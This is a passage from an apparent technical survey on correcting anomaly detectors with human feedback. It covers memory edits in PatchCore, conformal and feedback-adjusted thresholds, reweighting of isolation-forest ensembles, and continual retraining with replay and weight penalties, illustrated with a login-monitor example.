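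Adding all 784 patches is wasteful when the memory already covers most of them, and the extra ones can disturb decisions that were right. The researchers therefore tested a novelty gate. It admits a patch p only if

min ‖p − m‖ > τ_nov, taken over all patches m in the memory

The distance from p to the nearest stored patch must exceed τ_nov. The system sets this threshold once, before any corrections, as the median distance from normal patches in the review images to the original memory.

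The gate would not have prevented the miss in the factory example. The part at 6 was far from everything in the store, so the gate would have let it in. The gate keeps out redundant patches, but a patch can be new and normal and still be close to a defect.

### Why corrected images make bad test images

After a correction, the memory contains patches from the corrected image. If the team tests the detector on that image again, the detector compares the image with copies of its own patches, and the score drops. The lower score looks like learning even if the edit has made the detector worse on everything else. In the factory example, retesting the part at 6 gives a distance of zero, which doesn't show whether the detector catches the defect at 7.5.

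Abbas and colleagues avoided this by splitting each product's test images into a review pool (70%) and a held-out set (30%). Only pool images could receive corrections or influence the threshold. After each correction, they measured AUROC on the held-out images. They repeated this with 20 random splits for each of 15 kinds of product and material, allowing up to 30 corrections per run.

For toothbrushes, AUROC on the pool reached 1.000 in every split, while the held-out average was 0.972. Pool AUROC rose even for the products on which the detector was getting worse. An inspector who judged the system by the images already corrected would have seen steady improvement and carried on.

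### Results on 15 products

The table gives held-out AUROC before correction and the average change after it. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for testing 15 products.

| Product | Before | Change without gate | Change with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | +0.146* | +0.101* |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | +0.098* | +0.089* |
| Zipper | 0.877 | +0.054* | +0.051* |
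| Screw | 0.870 | +0.040* | +0.048* |
| Capsule | 0.940 | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Tile | 0.981 | −0.013* | −0.001 |
| Cable | 0.926 | −0.019 | +0.006 |
| Pill | 0.928 | −0.023* | +0.007 |
| Transistor | 0.962 | −0.024* | +0.005 |
| Grid | 0.866 | −0.047* | −0.031* |

The other five (bottle, carpet, hazelnut, leather and wood) started at about 0.99 or higher and barely moved.

Without the gate, corrections significantly improved results for four products and significantly worsened them for four others. The gains came where the memory had too few examples of normal variation. The toothbrush memory held only 470 patches, and a single correction could add up to 784 more. One correction accounted for nearly all of the improvement for toothbrushes.

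With the gate, only grid, a woven metal mesh, still got significantly worse. For tile, the gate admitted an average of 65 patches per correction, and tile no longer got worse. For grid it admitted 230, almost as many as the 236 for zipper, which improved. The researchers conclude that grid's errors don't come from gaps in the memory, but they have no explanation for them. A stricter gate reduced grid's loss to 0.019 but also removed much of metal nut's gain. They recommend leaving the gate on and checking every product separately on held-out images, which seems right because nothing in the method indicated that grid would get worse.

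The researchers also tested a new production line, with a memory built from ten normal photographs. Using the gate and up to 90 corrections, they significantly improved detection on 12 of the 15 products and harmed it on none. For the median product, the corrections closed 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set. The researchers claim that ten samples with corrections beat hundreds without them, which is true for metal nut and, narrowly, for carpet and hazelnut. The corrected toothbrush detector also beat the fully trained one, but the full toothbrush training set had only 60 photographs. On most of the other products, the fully trained detector was still better.

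All the verdicts in these experiments were simulated from the dataset's true labels, so the "reviewer" was never wrong. The reviewer also saw only images that the detector had misjudged. The toothbrush runs averaged 12.6 corrections from a pool of about 29 images, which the researchers count as 43% of the work of checking everything. A real inspector wouldn't know which images the detector had misjudged, so finding the same false alarms and misses would mean looking at all 29, although inspectors may already be checking the flagged ones.

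The gain also seems to come more from the additional normal images than from any property of the edits. Simply adding every normal toothbrush image in the pool gave a held-out AUROC of 0.974, almost identical to the 0.972 from corrections.

### Correcting misses achieved almost nothing

To separate the effects of the two kinds of edit, the researchers reran the toothbrush experiment with one kind at a time. On all 20 splits, correcting only false alarms gave exactly the same final AUROC as correcting both. Correcting only misses lowered AUROC by 0.013 on average and left it unchanged on 13 of the splits. They ran this comparison only on toothbrushes, so it is weak evidence about the other 14 products.

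The factory example shows how deleting a stored part can fix one error but cause another. A defect at 4.2 is only 1.2 from the stored part at 3, so the detector misses it. Deleting that stored part raises the defect's distance to 2.2, and the detector catches it. But the deletion also raises the distance of a good part at 4 from 1 to 2, which creates a false alarm.

PatchCore's deletions did little damage partly because they often removed patches that hadn't determined the score. The deletion rule picks a patch by its distance from the nearest stored patch, while the score uses the average distance from nine. When the researchers targeted the patch that had determined the score, AUROC fell from 0.81 to about 0.55. This was a single trial scored on the review images, but the drop is large enough to take seriously. The researchers deliberately kept the original rule.

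They also tried adding a second memory, of confirmed defects, and comparing each image with both. On held-out images, this lowered AUROC by 0.23 for pills and 0.30 for screws, because the defect memory made large areas of normal appearance look defective. So far, these edits have helped teach a detector what is normal, but not what a defect looks like. A missed defect is better kept as a labelled example for retraining or testing.

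### When a defect gets into the memory

A reviewer who wrongly marks a defective image as normal can add up to 784 of its patches to the detector's memory. That is about 6.5% of a memory near its limit of 12,000 patches, but ten times the 78 patches in the new production line's memory. A wrong verdict therefore does the most harm on the new line, which is also where the gains are largest. The novelty gate does not prevent this, because patches showing a defect tend to look new.

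Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, measured something similar when a memory is first built. They mixed photographs of defective items into the training images so that 5% of the images showed defects. PatchCore selects patches that cover as much variety as possible, so it tends to select rare ones. Defect patches were on average 16 to 41 times as common in the finished memory as among the candidate patches, depending on the dataset and the image features.

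They then filtered the training images before building the memory, keeping the half whose patches most resembled patches in other images. This removed practically all the defect patches, and average accuracy at locating defects improved in all 12 comparisons. Keeping 80% of the images raised accuracy further in all 12, although 11 of those memories contained more defect patches than the ones built from half the images.

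A filter like this would be risky for reviewed false alarms because they look unusual by definition, and it would tend to reject the images that fill gaps in a small memory. It is better to have a second reviewer check each image before adding it, and then to test the detector on known defects.

### Moving the threshold

The accountant's login scored 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.84 would clear it, along with every other event scoring between 0.80 and 0.84. If that range contains 250 of the day's 1,000 false alarms and five of the 80 intrusions the monitor catches, the change would save reviewers about 21 hours a day, but the monitor would miss those five intrusions. Precision would rise from 7.4% to 9.1%, and recall would fall from 80% to 75%.

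Restoring the old threshold takes seconds, but events that scored between the two thresholds in the meantime have no alerts or verdicts. The team also has to go back through the logs and flag them.

A team can choose a threshold to suit a chosen false alarm rate instead of one annoying alert. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain how. The team sets aside n normal cases that played no part in building the detector, called the calibration set. For a new case with score s, it calculates

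p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

and flags the case if p is at most α, the chosen rate. The chance of flagging a normal case is then no more than α, however good or bad the detector is. A poor detector will keep to the limit too, but will miss more anomalies.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping a new normal case with any calibration case wouldn't change the probability of the data. Drift violates this assumption. For example, if the calibration logins date from before staff began working at home, the real false alarm rate can be much higher than α. The false alarms that reviewers have closed can't serve as the calibration set on their own, because they all scored above the old threshold and would set the new one far too high.

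For the login monitor's current rate of 0.1%, the team needs at least 999 calibration events, since p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). That rate would still allow about 1,000 false alarms a day. Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the share of alerts that are false. In a demonstration on space shuttle data with the limit set at 20%, 18% of the alerts were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

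To get the same 20% with 100 alerts a day, the login monitor would have to flag no more than 20 of its 999,900 normal events, or one in 50,000, and still catch 80 intrusions. It currently flags one in 1,000 normal events to catch that many intrusions. Adjusting the threshold can't achieve this, because the scores of intrusions and normal events overlap too much.

### A threshold that limits misses

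In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) adjust the threshold continually as verdicts arrive. They treat normal cases as the positives, so the "false positives" in the title are anomalies that the detector accepts as normal. Their guarantee therefore limits missed anomalies but not false alarms.

At first, experts review every case. Later they review all the alerts and a random fraction q of the unflagged cases, which was 20% in the tests. An anomaly found among the unflagged cases counts 1/q times, as in Stripe's weighting of the payments it let through. After each case, the method picks the highest threshold for which

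estimated miss rate + ψ ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate, such as 5%, and ψ is a safety margin for uncertainty:

ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] ), with c = 1 − β + β/q²

N is the number of anomalies that experts have confirmed, β is the share of them that came from random checks, L is the number of thresholds being considered, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The margin shrinks as N grows and widens sharply if q is small.

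Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, once experts have confirmed enough anomalies, the true miss rate stays at or below α at every later step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that cases are independent, that the score distributions of both anomalies and normal cases stay the same, and that very few scores are extreme. The method also treats every expert verdict as correct, so if reviewers dismiss 5% of real anomalies, the miss rate estimate leaves them out.

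The proven margin is very cautious. With a 5% limit on misses, a 20% chance of failure and 1,000 possible thresholds, the method needs about 17,000 confirmed anomalies before it can stop reviewing everything. The experiments used a narrower margin, which was tuned on simulated coin tosses and which the proof doesn't cover. With that margin, misses stayed within 5% in the tests where conditions didn't change. The method found its first usable threshold after 1,770 cases when 20% were anomalies and after 14,167 when 2.5% were, which is roughly 350 anomalies in both tests.

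The login monitor would take three and a half days to encounter 350 intrusions, and in that time reviewers would have to check 3.5 million events, which would take about 290,000 hours. Afterwards they would still have to check nearly 200,000 unflagged events a day. The method makes more sense where unusual cases are common and experts already look at most of them, as in the researchers' example of brain scans.

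It also works less well when the anomalies change. In tests with a sudden change halfway through, the detector missed more anomalies than the limit allowed until newer verdicts outweighed the old ones. Using only the most recent confirmed anomalies shortened that period, but the smaller sample kept the margin wider, so experts had more alerts to review.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method to detectors whose scoring also changes, through periodic retraining. Its proof uses only verdicts on cases that arrived after the latest change, because the earlier ones had already influenced the new scores. The same caution should apply to a memory edit. Storing one new example changes the scores of everything near it, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable.

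Abbas and colleagues recalculated PatchCore's threshold after every edit, setting it so that about 10% of the normal images in the review pool scored above it. But the pool included images they had just corrected, which now scored low because the memory contained their own patches. This lowers the threshold, which could bring back some of the false alarms the edits were meant to remove on a production line. Held-out AUROC doesn't measure this effect because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A factory using the method should set the threshold on normal images that have never entered the memory.

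## Reweighting a group of detectors from verdicts

A team can correct a detector that combines several smaller ones by changing how much each member counts, without retraining the members or editing any stored examples. In *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (2016), Das, Wong and colleagues introduced the best-known way of choosing the new weights, Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD). It runs as a loop:

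1. Each member gives every case a score.
2. The software ranks the cases by the weighted sum of their scores. All the weights start equal.
3. A person judges the highest-ranked case that nobody has judged yet.
4. The software refits the weights to all the verdicts so far and goes back to step 2, until the reviewer has used up a fixed budget of cases.

In the first version, each member scored the data along one random direction, giving rare values high scores. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, used the regions of an isolation forest instead. An isolation forest is a set of trees that repeatedly split the data at random. Unusual cases end up alone after fewer splits, so regions reached in few splits get high scores. Each final region is treated as a member with its own weight, so a forest of 100 trees has several thousand weights.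 Changing one weight affects only the cases in its region, so a correction can be much narrower than reweighting a whole detector.

### What the refit minimises

In the 2017 version, the software looks for the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

C_A × L_A(q) + L_N(q) + C_ξ × [L_A(q′) + L_N(q′)] + ‖w − w₀‖²

Here the cut-off q is the score at the edge of the top 3% of cases under the previous weights. A confirmed anomaly that scores below q incurs a penalty equal to the shortfall, and L_A(q) is the average of those penalties. A case judged normal that scores at or above q incurs a penalty equal to the excess, and L_N(q) is the average of those. The bracket repeats both penalties with q′ in place of q, where q′ is the score the case at the cut-off would get under the new weights.

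Das and colleagues set C_A to 100, so an average shortfall among anomalies counts 100 times as much as the same average excess among normal cases. They set C_ξ to 0.001, because a large value keeps the search near anomalies that reviewers have already found.

The total helps prevent forgetting in two ways. Old verdicts stay in the averages, so an anomaly that a reviewer confirmed early on still adds a penalty if it later drops below the cut-off. This works much like replay, but it does nothing for cases that nobody has judged. The last term, the squared distance between the new weights and the equal starting weights w₀, helps protect those cases. Moving the weights away from w₀ adds a penalty, so the software does so only if the other penalties fall by more. Das and colleagues added the term partly because the original detector already worked well, and they wanted to adjust it without drastic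 changes.

### How one correction can hide another anomaly

For example, a login monitor might have two detectors. One scores how unusual the hour is, and the other scores how unfamiliar the device is. For simplicity, their weights add up to 1.

| Case | Hour | Device | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmless night login | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
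| B: stolen password, used by day on a new device | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C: intruder at night on an employee's own laptop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

With equal weights, A ranks first, and the reviewer judges it normal. Shifting the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 puts B first, as the team wanted, but lowers C's score from 0.45 to 0.31. If the alert threshold is 0.35, the monitor now misses C, which is another kind of anomaly, and still flags A, the false alarm that prompted the correction.

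A smaller shift would have been enough. With weights of 0.41 and 0.59, B scores slightly higher than A (0.554 against 0.546), and C stays above the threshold at 0.39. The last term of the objective favours the smaller shift, adding 0.016 for it and 0.08 for the larger one.

However, the term contains no information about C. It resists all changes equally, including those a team needs after drift. It can also be too weak. In a later paper, Das and colleagues multiplied it by 0.5 divided by the number of verdicts, so the pull towards equal weights is 300 times weaker after 300 verdicts than after the first. The other penalties are averages and don't shrink in the same way. To keep catching cases like C, a team should enter known examples of each kind as confirmed anomalies before the first refit.

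### How many more anomalies reviewers find

Das and colleagues tested the tree version of AAD on eight public datasets with between 1,191 and 286,048 cases, of which 0.9% to 7% were anomalies. The verdicts came from the datasets' true labels instead of a human reviewer, with a limit of 60 verdicts on the four smaller datasets and 100 on the others. AAD never did worse than the same forest without feedback, and it sometimes found twice as many anomalies. On a set of 3,251 thyroid records, a refit took less than a second with one verdict and about 40 seconds with 100.

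With 300 verdicts, Das and colleagues found up to 250% more anomalies than the unchanged forest did, again on the thyroid records. That is a lot of verdicts for the smallest dataset, where 300 cases are a quarter of the total. They also showed that the software needed many more verdicts to find the first few anomalies when the weights started at random instead of equal.

These results are all counts of the anomalies among the cases that people reviewed. Das and colleagues state that AAD's goal is to maximise this count, not to perform well on unseen cases. Like average recall, the count can hide a decline in detecting one kind of anomaly.

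An experiment on the Yeast dataset shows how that happens. The dataset has three classes of anomaly, and Das and colleagues counted only one at a time as anomalous. For the class called POX, the forest adjusted with feedback found more anomalies at first, but the unchanged forest later overtook it. Some POX cases formed a cluster that was easy to find once a reviewer had confirmed one of them. The rest were scattered among normal cases, and each "normal" verdict also lowered the scores of any anomalies nearby.

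Showing reviewers more varied cases may help. When the software picked three dissimilar cases from the top ten instead of taking the top three, reviewers saw more classes on most datasets and found about as many anomalies.

### Feedback on a stream of data

In the streaming experiments by Das and colleagues, data arrived in windows of 1,024 or 4,096 cases, with 20 verdicts per window. The software kept only the highest-scoring unjudged cases in memory. These are the results for the three datasets with the most drift:

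| Data | Total verdicts | Anomalies found by plain forest | Anomalies found with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 3,000 | 41% | 80% |
| Electricity prices | 1,500 | 29% | 35% |
| Weather | 1,000 | 14% | 28% |

The set-up makes both methods look better than they would on a real stream. Only 20 verdicts from the budget were used per window, so more than half of the verdicts on each dataset came after the last window had arrived. A real stream has no such pause for catching up. However, feedback was also ahead before the last window arrived. After 250 verdicts on the weather data, the method with feedback had found 11% of the anomalies, and the plain forest had found 1%.

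When the data drifts, the software has to replace old trees with new ones built on recent data. Replacing a tree deletes its learned weights, and the new tree's regions start at a default value, so each replacement loses some of what the reviewers taught. Replacing 80% of the trees in every window gave the best result of any setting on the electricity data (39% found) but the worst on the weather data (21%).

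Das and colleagues therefore replace a tree only if the spread of cases across its regions has changed by more than a set limit. To set the limit, they split one window at random into halves and measure how much the halves differ. They replace no trees until at least 10 of the 100 exceed the limit. This test gave the best results on the land cover data, and on the other two datasets it came within about three percentage points of the best fixed rate. The test is a sensible default because nobody knows the best fixed rate in advance.

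### A simpler update after each verdict

AAD refits to every past verdict each time and has several settings to choose. A 2018 alternative from Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, has one main setting, a learning rate. After each verdict it takes a single step to reduce a loss, which in the simpler of its two main versions is

loss = −y × score

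where y is 1 for an anomaly and −1 for a normal case. In its most basic form, the step adds a fraction of the judged case's member scores to the weights, or subtracts it if the case was normal. With a learning rate of 0.1, the verdict on A would change the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.41 and 0.47. The other version turns the scores into probabilities across the whole dataset. It sometimes ranks cases better but takes more computation.

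The approach has a mathematical guarantee about regret, the difference between its total loss and the loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Under fairly general conditions, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of verdicts, so the average regret per verdict shrinks towards zero. But Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the loss is a stand-in for the real aim of finding anomalies quickly. The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular kind of anomaly, and no step checks whether the cases in earlier verdicts are still ranked correctly.

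They tried the method on records of staged attacks from an exercise run by DARPA, the American military research agency. With feedback, analysts reached the malicious files and processes significantly earlier than they did with a fixed ranking.

Results are mixed on whether the 2018 method beats AAD. Siddiqui and colleagues reported significant improvements over AAD. Das and colleagues later found the two methods about equal on most datasets, with AAD slightly behind on mammography data and far ahead on weather data. In the 2025 comparison described next, AAD on an isolation forest had the higher F1 score on 28 of 33 datasets. A stronger reason to use the 2018 method is that it is easy to build and tune.

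### Data with hundreds of features

Dinkins, Wong and colleagues, in *Incorporating Interactive User Feedback through Precision Matrix Adjustments for High-Dimensional Anomaly Detection*, proposed a method in 2025 that reweights directions in the data instead of detectors. A case's anomaly score is its squared distance from the average case μ:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ A (x − μ)

A is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. It gives more weight to deviations from the average in directions where the data normally vary little. When a reviewer confirms an anomaly, the software adds a matrix to A that increases distances along the line from the average to that case. When a reviewer marks a case as normal, the software reduces distances along the line from the average to that case, but limits the reduction so that no distance becomes negative.

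Suppose there are two features, the average is at (0, 0) and A starts with no preferred direction. A case at (3, 4) scores 3² + 4² = 25. If a reviewer confirms it as an anomaly, its score doubles to 50, before a further step that adjusts each feature's weight. A case at (−4, 3), at right angles to the first, stays at 25. But a case at (−3, −4) also rises to 50, although it lies on the opposite side of the average and may have nothing in common with the confirmed anomaly.

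Dinkins and colleagues gave each method 50 correct verdicts and then measured F1 on the whole dataset, flagging the top 5% of cases. This measure is closer to what a team with a deployed detector needs than a count of anomalies found during review. The datasets had between 51 and 512 features, and most consisted of images that a neural network had converted into numbers. One of the new method's two versions scored highest on 28 of the 33 datasets. Updates usually took less than 0.2 seconds.

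The basic version improved F1 over the same distance score without feedback on 30 of 33 datasets and left it unchanged on two. On the last dataset, where the normal cases were handwritten digits and the anomalies were Japanese characters, F1 fell from 0.740 to 0.137. A second version, which measures distance from several averages instead of one, reached 0.560 there.

The researchers suggest that a single average poorly represents several distinct groups of normal cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score without feedback used the same average and did well. Fifty correct verdicts ruined a good detector, and a team would have found out only by comparing it with the original on cases outside the review queue.

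### What astronomers found interesting

The SNAD project uses AAD to search for unusual objects in surveys of the night sky. Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019), in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, first tried it on 7,223 simulated light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. Reviewing 145 of them turned up 11 anomalies with a plain isolation forest and 117 with feedback. The breakdown is less flattering:

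| Kind of anomaly | In the data | Found by plain forest | Found with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-instability supernovae (predicted explosions of very massive stars) | 184 | 4 | 112 |
| Binary microlensing (a pair of stars magnifying a star behind them) | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| An unusually dim type of supernova (1991bg-like) | 47 | 0 | 0 |

With feedback, the detectors found ten times as many anomalies overall but slightly fewer microlensing events. When the researchers counted only microlensing events as anomalies, the detectors found 11 with feedback.

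They then tested both methods on 1,999 real objects from a supernova catalogue. Two supernova specialists, who had no part in developing the software, examined the top 40 candidates from each method and searched the literature on each one. They confirmed 6 anomalies from the plain forest and 11 from AAD, about 80% more. The first confirmed anomaly was 14th in AAD's list and 20th in the forest's. One of the 11 looks unusual only because the catalogue contains faulty measurements, so 10 may be a fairer count.

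The two methods had only one find in common. The plain forest's other five finds, including all three of its superluminous supernovae, weren't among AAD's 40 candidates, while five of AAD's 11 finds were 1991bg-like supernovae. The experts' verdicts on other objects had pushed the superluminous supernovae down the list, as the verdict on A did to C, even though the experts had never marked any superluminous supernova as uninteresting. This was a single run, and the missing objects may have ranked just below the top 40.

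In *SNAD*, Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) distinguish outliers, which are statistically unusual, from anomalies, which are scientifically interesting. Many outliers are camera faults or processing errors. In one search of about 26.5 million light curves, the team inspected 2,100 outliers that AAD had selected and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, including 57 that nobody had reported before.

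Whether an anomaly is interesting depends on the expert and the task. A supernova specialist may overlook an odd feature in a pulsating star that a specialist in those stars would spot at once. Flares from small red stars are well known, but someone cataloguing these flares wants to see them. The same problem arises in security, where Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of a password file whose pattern of use differs from that of other system files for reasons any analyst would understand.

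A "not interesting" verdict is therefore a poor basis for weights that several teams share. If the login monitor serves both a fraud team and a malware team, each will dismiss cases the other wants. If the company records which task each verdict was for, it can fit separate weights for each team while they all use the same detectors.

### When no weights will work

In the login example, no positive weights can rank intruder C above the harmless login A, because A scores higher on both members. A negative weight could, but then a high score from that member would count as evidence that a login was harmless. Weighting tree regions has a similar limit, because two logins that fall into the same region of every tree get the same score whatever the weights.

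A team can check for this before asking reviewers for more verdicts. If a persistent false alarm scores at least as high as a confirmed intrusion on every detector in the group, the group needs a new detector or a new input. The hired password testers are an example, since none of the monitor's inputs shows that they have a contract. Das and colleagues note that there is no statistical solution when attackers imitate normal behaviour, and the designer has to choose features that reveal the difference.

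Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, tested what a new input can do. SNAD's experts wanted to see fewer artefacts, such as satellite trails and camera faults. The researchers trained a classifier on 3,311 objects that the experts had already labelled, about half of them artefacts, and added its output to the 54 features that the forest used. They ran each method three times on about 67 million light curves and checked the top 100 objects each time. The table shows how many were artefacts:

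| Run | Plain forest | AAD | Plain forest, new input | AAD, new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 48 | 59 | 34 | 21 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

Without the new input, AAD showed the experts more artefacts than the plain forest did in two of the three runs, even though the experts rejected every one. Artefacts are so varied that they were scattered across the forest's regions, and no region separated them well from real objects. With the new input, a few regions contained mostly artefacts, and AAD could lower the weights of those regions. The plain forest gained less because it can't change its weights. In the third run, AAD already showed few artefacts, and the new input didn't help.

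The new input also changed which real objects AAD found. In each run, at most one real object appeared in the results both with and without the new input, so a team that adds an input should check that earlier finds still rank highly. The team also has to build a new forest, whose regions start with equal weights, and it needs the reviewers' saved verdicts to recover what the old forest learned.

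## Retraining on verdicts while keeping earlier learning

When neither an edit nor a new set of weights will fix the login monitor, the team has to retrain it. The simplest way is to train a new detector from scratch on every labelled case that is still valid, old and new. This avoids the overwriting that happens when a detector trains only on new cases, so it is the baseline for judging methods that use fewer resources.

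That baseline is hard to beat. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on real photographs of 15 kinds of product and material at once. The detector's average AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.957 for 15 separate detectors of the same design.

The main drawbacks of full retraining are the data and time it needs. The login monitor processes 365 million events a year, so a practical training set would hold all 29,200 intrusions it caught and a sample of the normal events. Faber, Kanan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Continual Anomaly Detection*, that privacy rules or storage limits may prevent a team from keeping old data, and that full retraining can carry over mislabelled cases from old logs unnoticed. A new detector may also get individual cases wrong that the old one got right (negative flips),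 although a team can train against these directly.

Detectors that train only on normal cases also cannot add a reported miss to their training data. In *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning* (2019), Du, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this on logs from a cluster of 203 computers. When they added the corrected false alarms to the normal examples and retrained from scratch, false alarms fell from 877 to 21, but misses rose from 922 to 2,236. Their own method, which also learns from misses, ended with 157 false alarms and 32 misses. Both detectors had already received corrections for errors in the test data, so these figures show how well each learned the corrections, not how it would do on new logs.

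Retraining took 29 minutes, while the correction method took about one second per correction. That difference matters if every correction has to take effect immediately. But all 433 corrections would take about eight minutes, so the method would save little time for a team that retrains once a night on a dataset this small.

### When old data should go

Old normal cases harm a detector once the behaviour they record is no longer normal. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Kyoto University's network. Connections using UDP, a common internet protocol, made up less than 0.2% of the traffic in 2011–13 and more than 85% in 2014–15. A detector trained mainly on the earlier years would have a badly outdated model of normal traffic.

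Users sometimes return to their old behaviour. In login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one user had 45 permitted destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. If a team keeps the third week's logins as normal examples, an intruder with that account could reach about 300 extra machines without looking unusual. But deleting those logins would bring back false alarms if the user resumed that work.

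Faber and colleagues note in their earlier work on lifelong learning that forgetting is useful when only current behaviour matters. In crowd monitoring, for example, only the people now in view are relevant. But when conditions recur, a detector that forgets has to relearn them each time. If four conditions each occur 100 times in rotation, it needs 400 updates and makes mistakes before each one, whereas a detector that remembers needs only four updates.

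The accountant works late at the end of each quarter, so a monitor trained on only the past two months would have no examples of this when the next quarter ends. The team should therefore delete normal cases for a reason, such as the closure of an office, and not just because they are old. It should usually keep confirmed intrusions longer than normal cases, since attackers can return to an old method.

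### Measuring what an update loses

Suppose the login monitor has learned one new kind of intrusion with each version. The team tests every version on the same past intrusions and records its recall:

| Version | Password guessing | Stolen passwords | Hijacked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | not yet learned | not yet learned |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | not yet learned |
| 3 | 86% | 60% | 70% |

A forgetting measure compares the latest version with the best earlier one. In the form that Chae and colleagues use, it is

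forgetting = (1/K) × Σ (best earlier score − final score)

where the sum runs over the K kinds of anomaly that the detector learned before the final version. Password guessing has fallen from 90% to 86%, a loss of 4 points, and stolen passwords from 75% to 60%, a loss of 15. The average is 9.5 points.

Other formulas give different results for the same table. The formula in the survey by Faber and colleagues also includes the newest kind, which the monitor has had no chance to forget, and this lowers the average to 6.3. Another common measure, backward transfer, averages over all later versions the change since each kind was first learned. The changes are −6, −4 and −15, so backward transfer is −8.3. A team should state its formula and keep the full table, because none of these averages shows that stolen passwords account for most of the loss.

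A low forgetting score is also no evidence of a good detector. A monitor that caught 20% of intrusions in every version would have a forgetting score of zero. Chae and colleagues found real examples when they tested two published methods, CDAD and IUF, that keep updating one detector as new products arrive:

| Method and data | Average AUROC when first learned | Final average AUROC | Forgetting |
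|---|---|---|---|
| CDAD, 15 products | 0.917 | 0.633 | 0.303 |
| IUF, 15 products | 0.757 | 0.740 | 0.039 |
| CDAD, 12 products | 0.849 | 0.557 | 0.326 |
| IUF, 12 products | 0.579 | 0.598 | 0.005 |

IUF forgot almost nothing on the 12 products, but it had never been much better than chance. Its forgetting score was low partly because gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Five of the 11 earlier products lost about 7 points each, and the other six gained about 5. Forgetting should be reported with the detector's actual scores and its false alarms, since a monitor can keep its recall simply by flagging more events.

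### Replay

For replay, the team keeps a small buffer of old cases and draws on it for every training batch. The team then adds some of the new cases to the buffer for next time.

Faber and colleagues tested a buffer of 3,000 cases, balanced across the conditions learned so far, with five kinds of detector on network and power-plant data. In 54 of 60 comparisons, the buffer gave a higher average AUROC than updating on new data alone. With a detector that compares each case with its neighbours, AUROC on solar-power data rose from 0.71 to 0.95, almost as high as the 0.96 achieved with a separate detector for each condition.

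In one exception, on an arrangement of network traffic, replay improved an isolation forest's backward transfer from −0.45 to −0.08 but lowered its average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.48. The forest forgot less because it had learned each condition less well. With replay, a single detector has to fit all the conditions in the buffer at once, and it may not be able to.

Buffers most often fail by leaving out something important. A random sample of 3,000 of the login monitor's events would contain an intrusion less than one time in three, so the team has to store confirmed intrusions separately, with enough of each kind. Storage space is rarely a problem. If each event consists of 50 numbers, a buffer of 3,000 events takes up about 600 kilobytes. Training on the extra cases is usually a greater burden than storing them. Because every update reuses the buffer, checking its verdicts is a good use of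 a second reviewer's time.

If a team can't keep real cases, it can train a generator to imitate them. Faber and colleagues warn in their survey that the generator can itself forget, or produce a biased selection, and so degrade the detector unnoticed. In the product tests by Chae and colleagues, a detector updated with generated photographs reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the 15 products and 0.883 on the 12. Training on all the real photographs together gave 0.989 and 0.959.

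Weiß and colleagues used replay to retrain their automated parking system, taking 60% of each training batch from data after the software update and 40% from data before it. F1 on the new data took about 5,000 training steps to recover to 0.65. On the old data, F1 started at 0.64, reached 0.69 within 1,000 steps and stayed there for the rest of the run.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to replay. The researchers chose the 60/40 split by experiment but reported no results for other splits or for training without old examples. The system might have forgotten little even without replay. Retraining also changed only the network that picks one of seven detectors for each service, not the detectors themselves.

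The study covers one software update, and its drift statistics come from a single series, the processor use of the service that manages parking spaces. One of the three drift tests gave 0.1475 before the update and 0.2234 after it, with an alarm level of 0.15. The reading before the update was so close to the alarm level that ordinary variation might have pushed it above, and one series can't show how often that would happen.

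### Penalising changes to important weights

A team can also protect old learning without replaying old cases. After the original training, it works out how much each of the network's weights matters to the old cases. Later updates can change the unimportant weights freely but pay a penalty for changing the important ones. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It minimises

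ℓ_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where ℓ_new is the loss on the new cases, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Take a network with a single weight. The old cases fit best when the weight is 1, and the loss on the new cases is ½(θ − 3)², which is smallest at 3. With λ = 1, the update minimises

½(θ − 3)² + ½F(θ − 1)²

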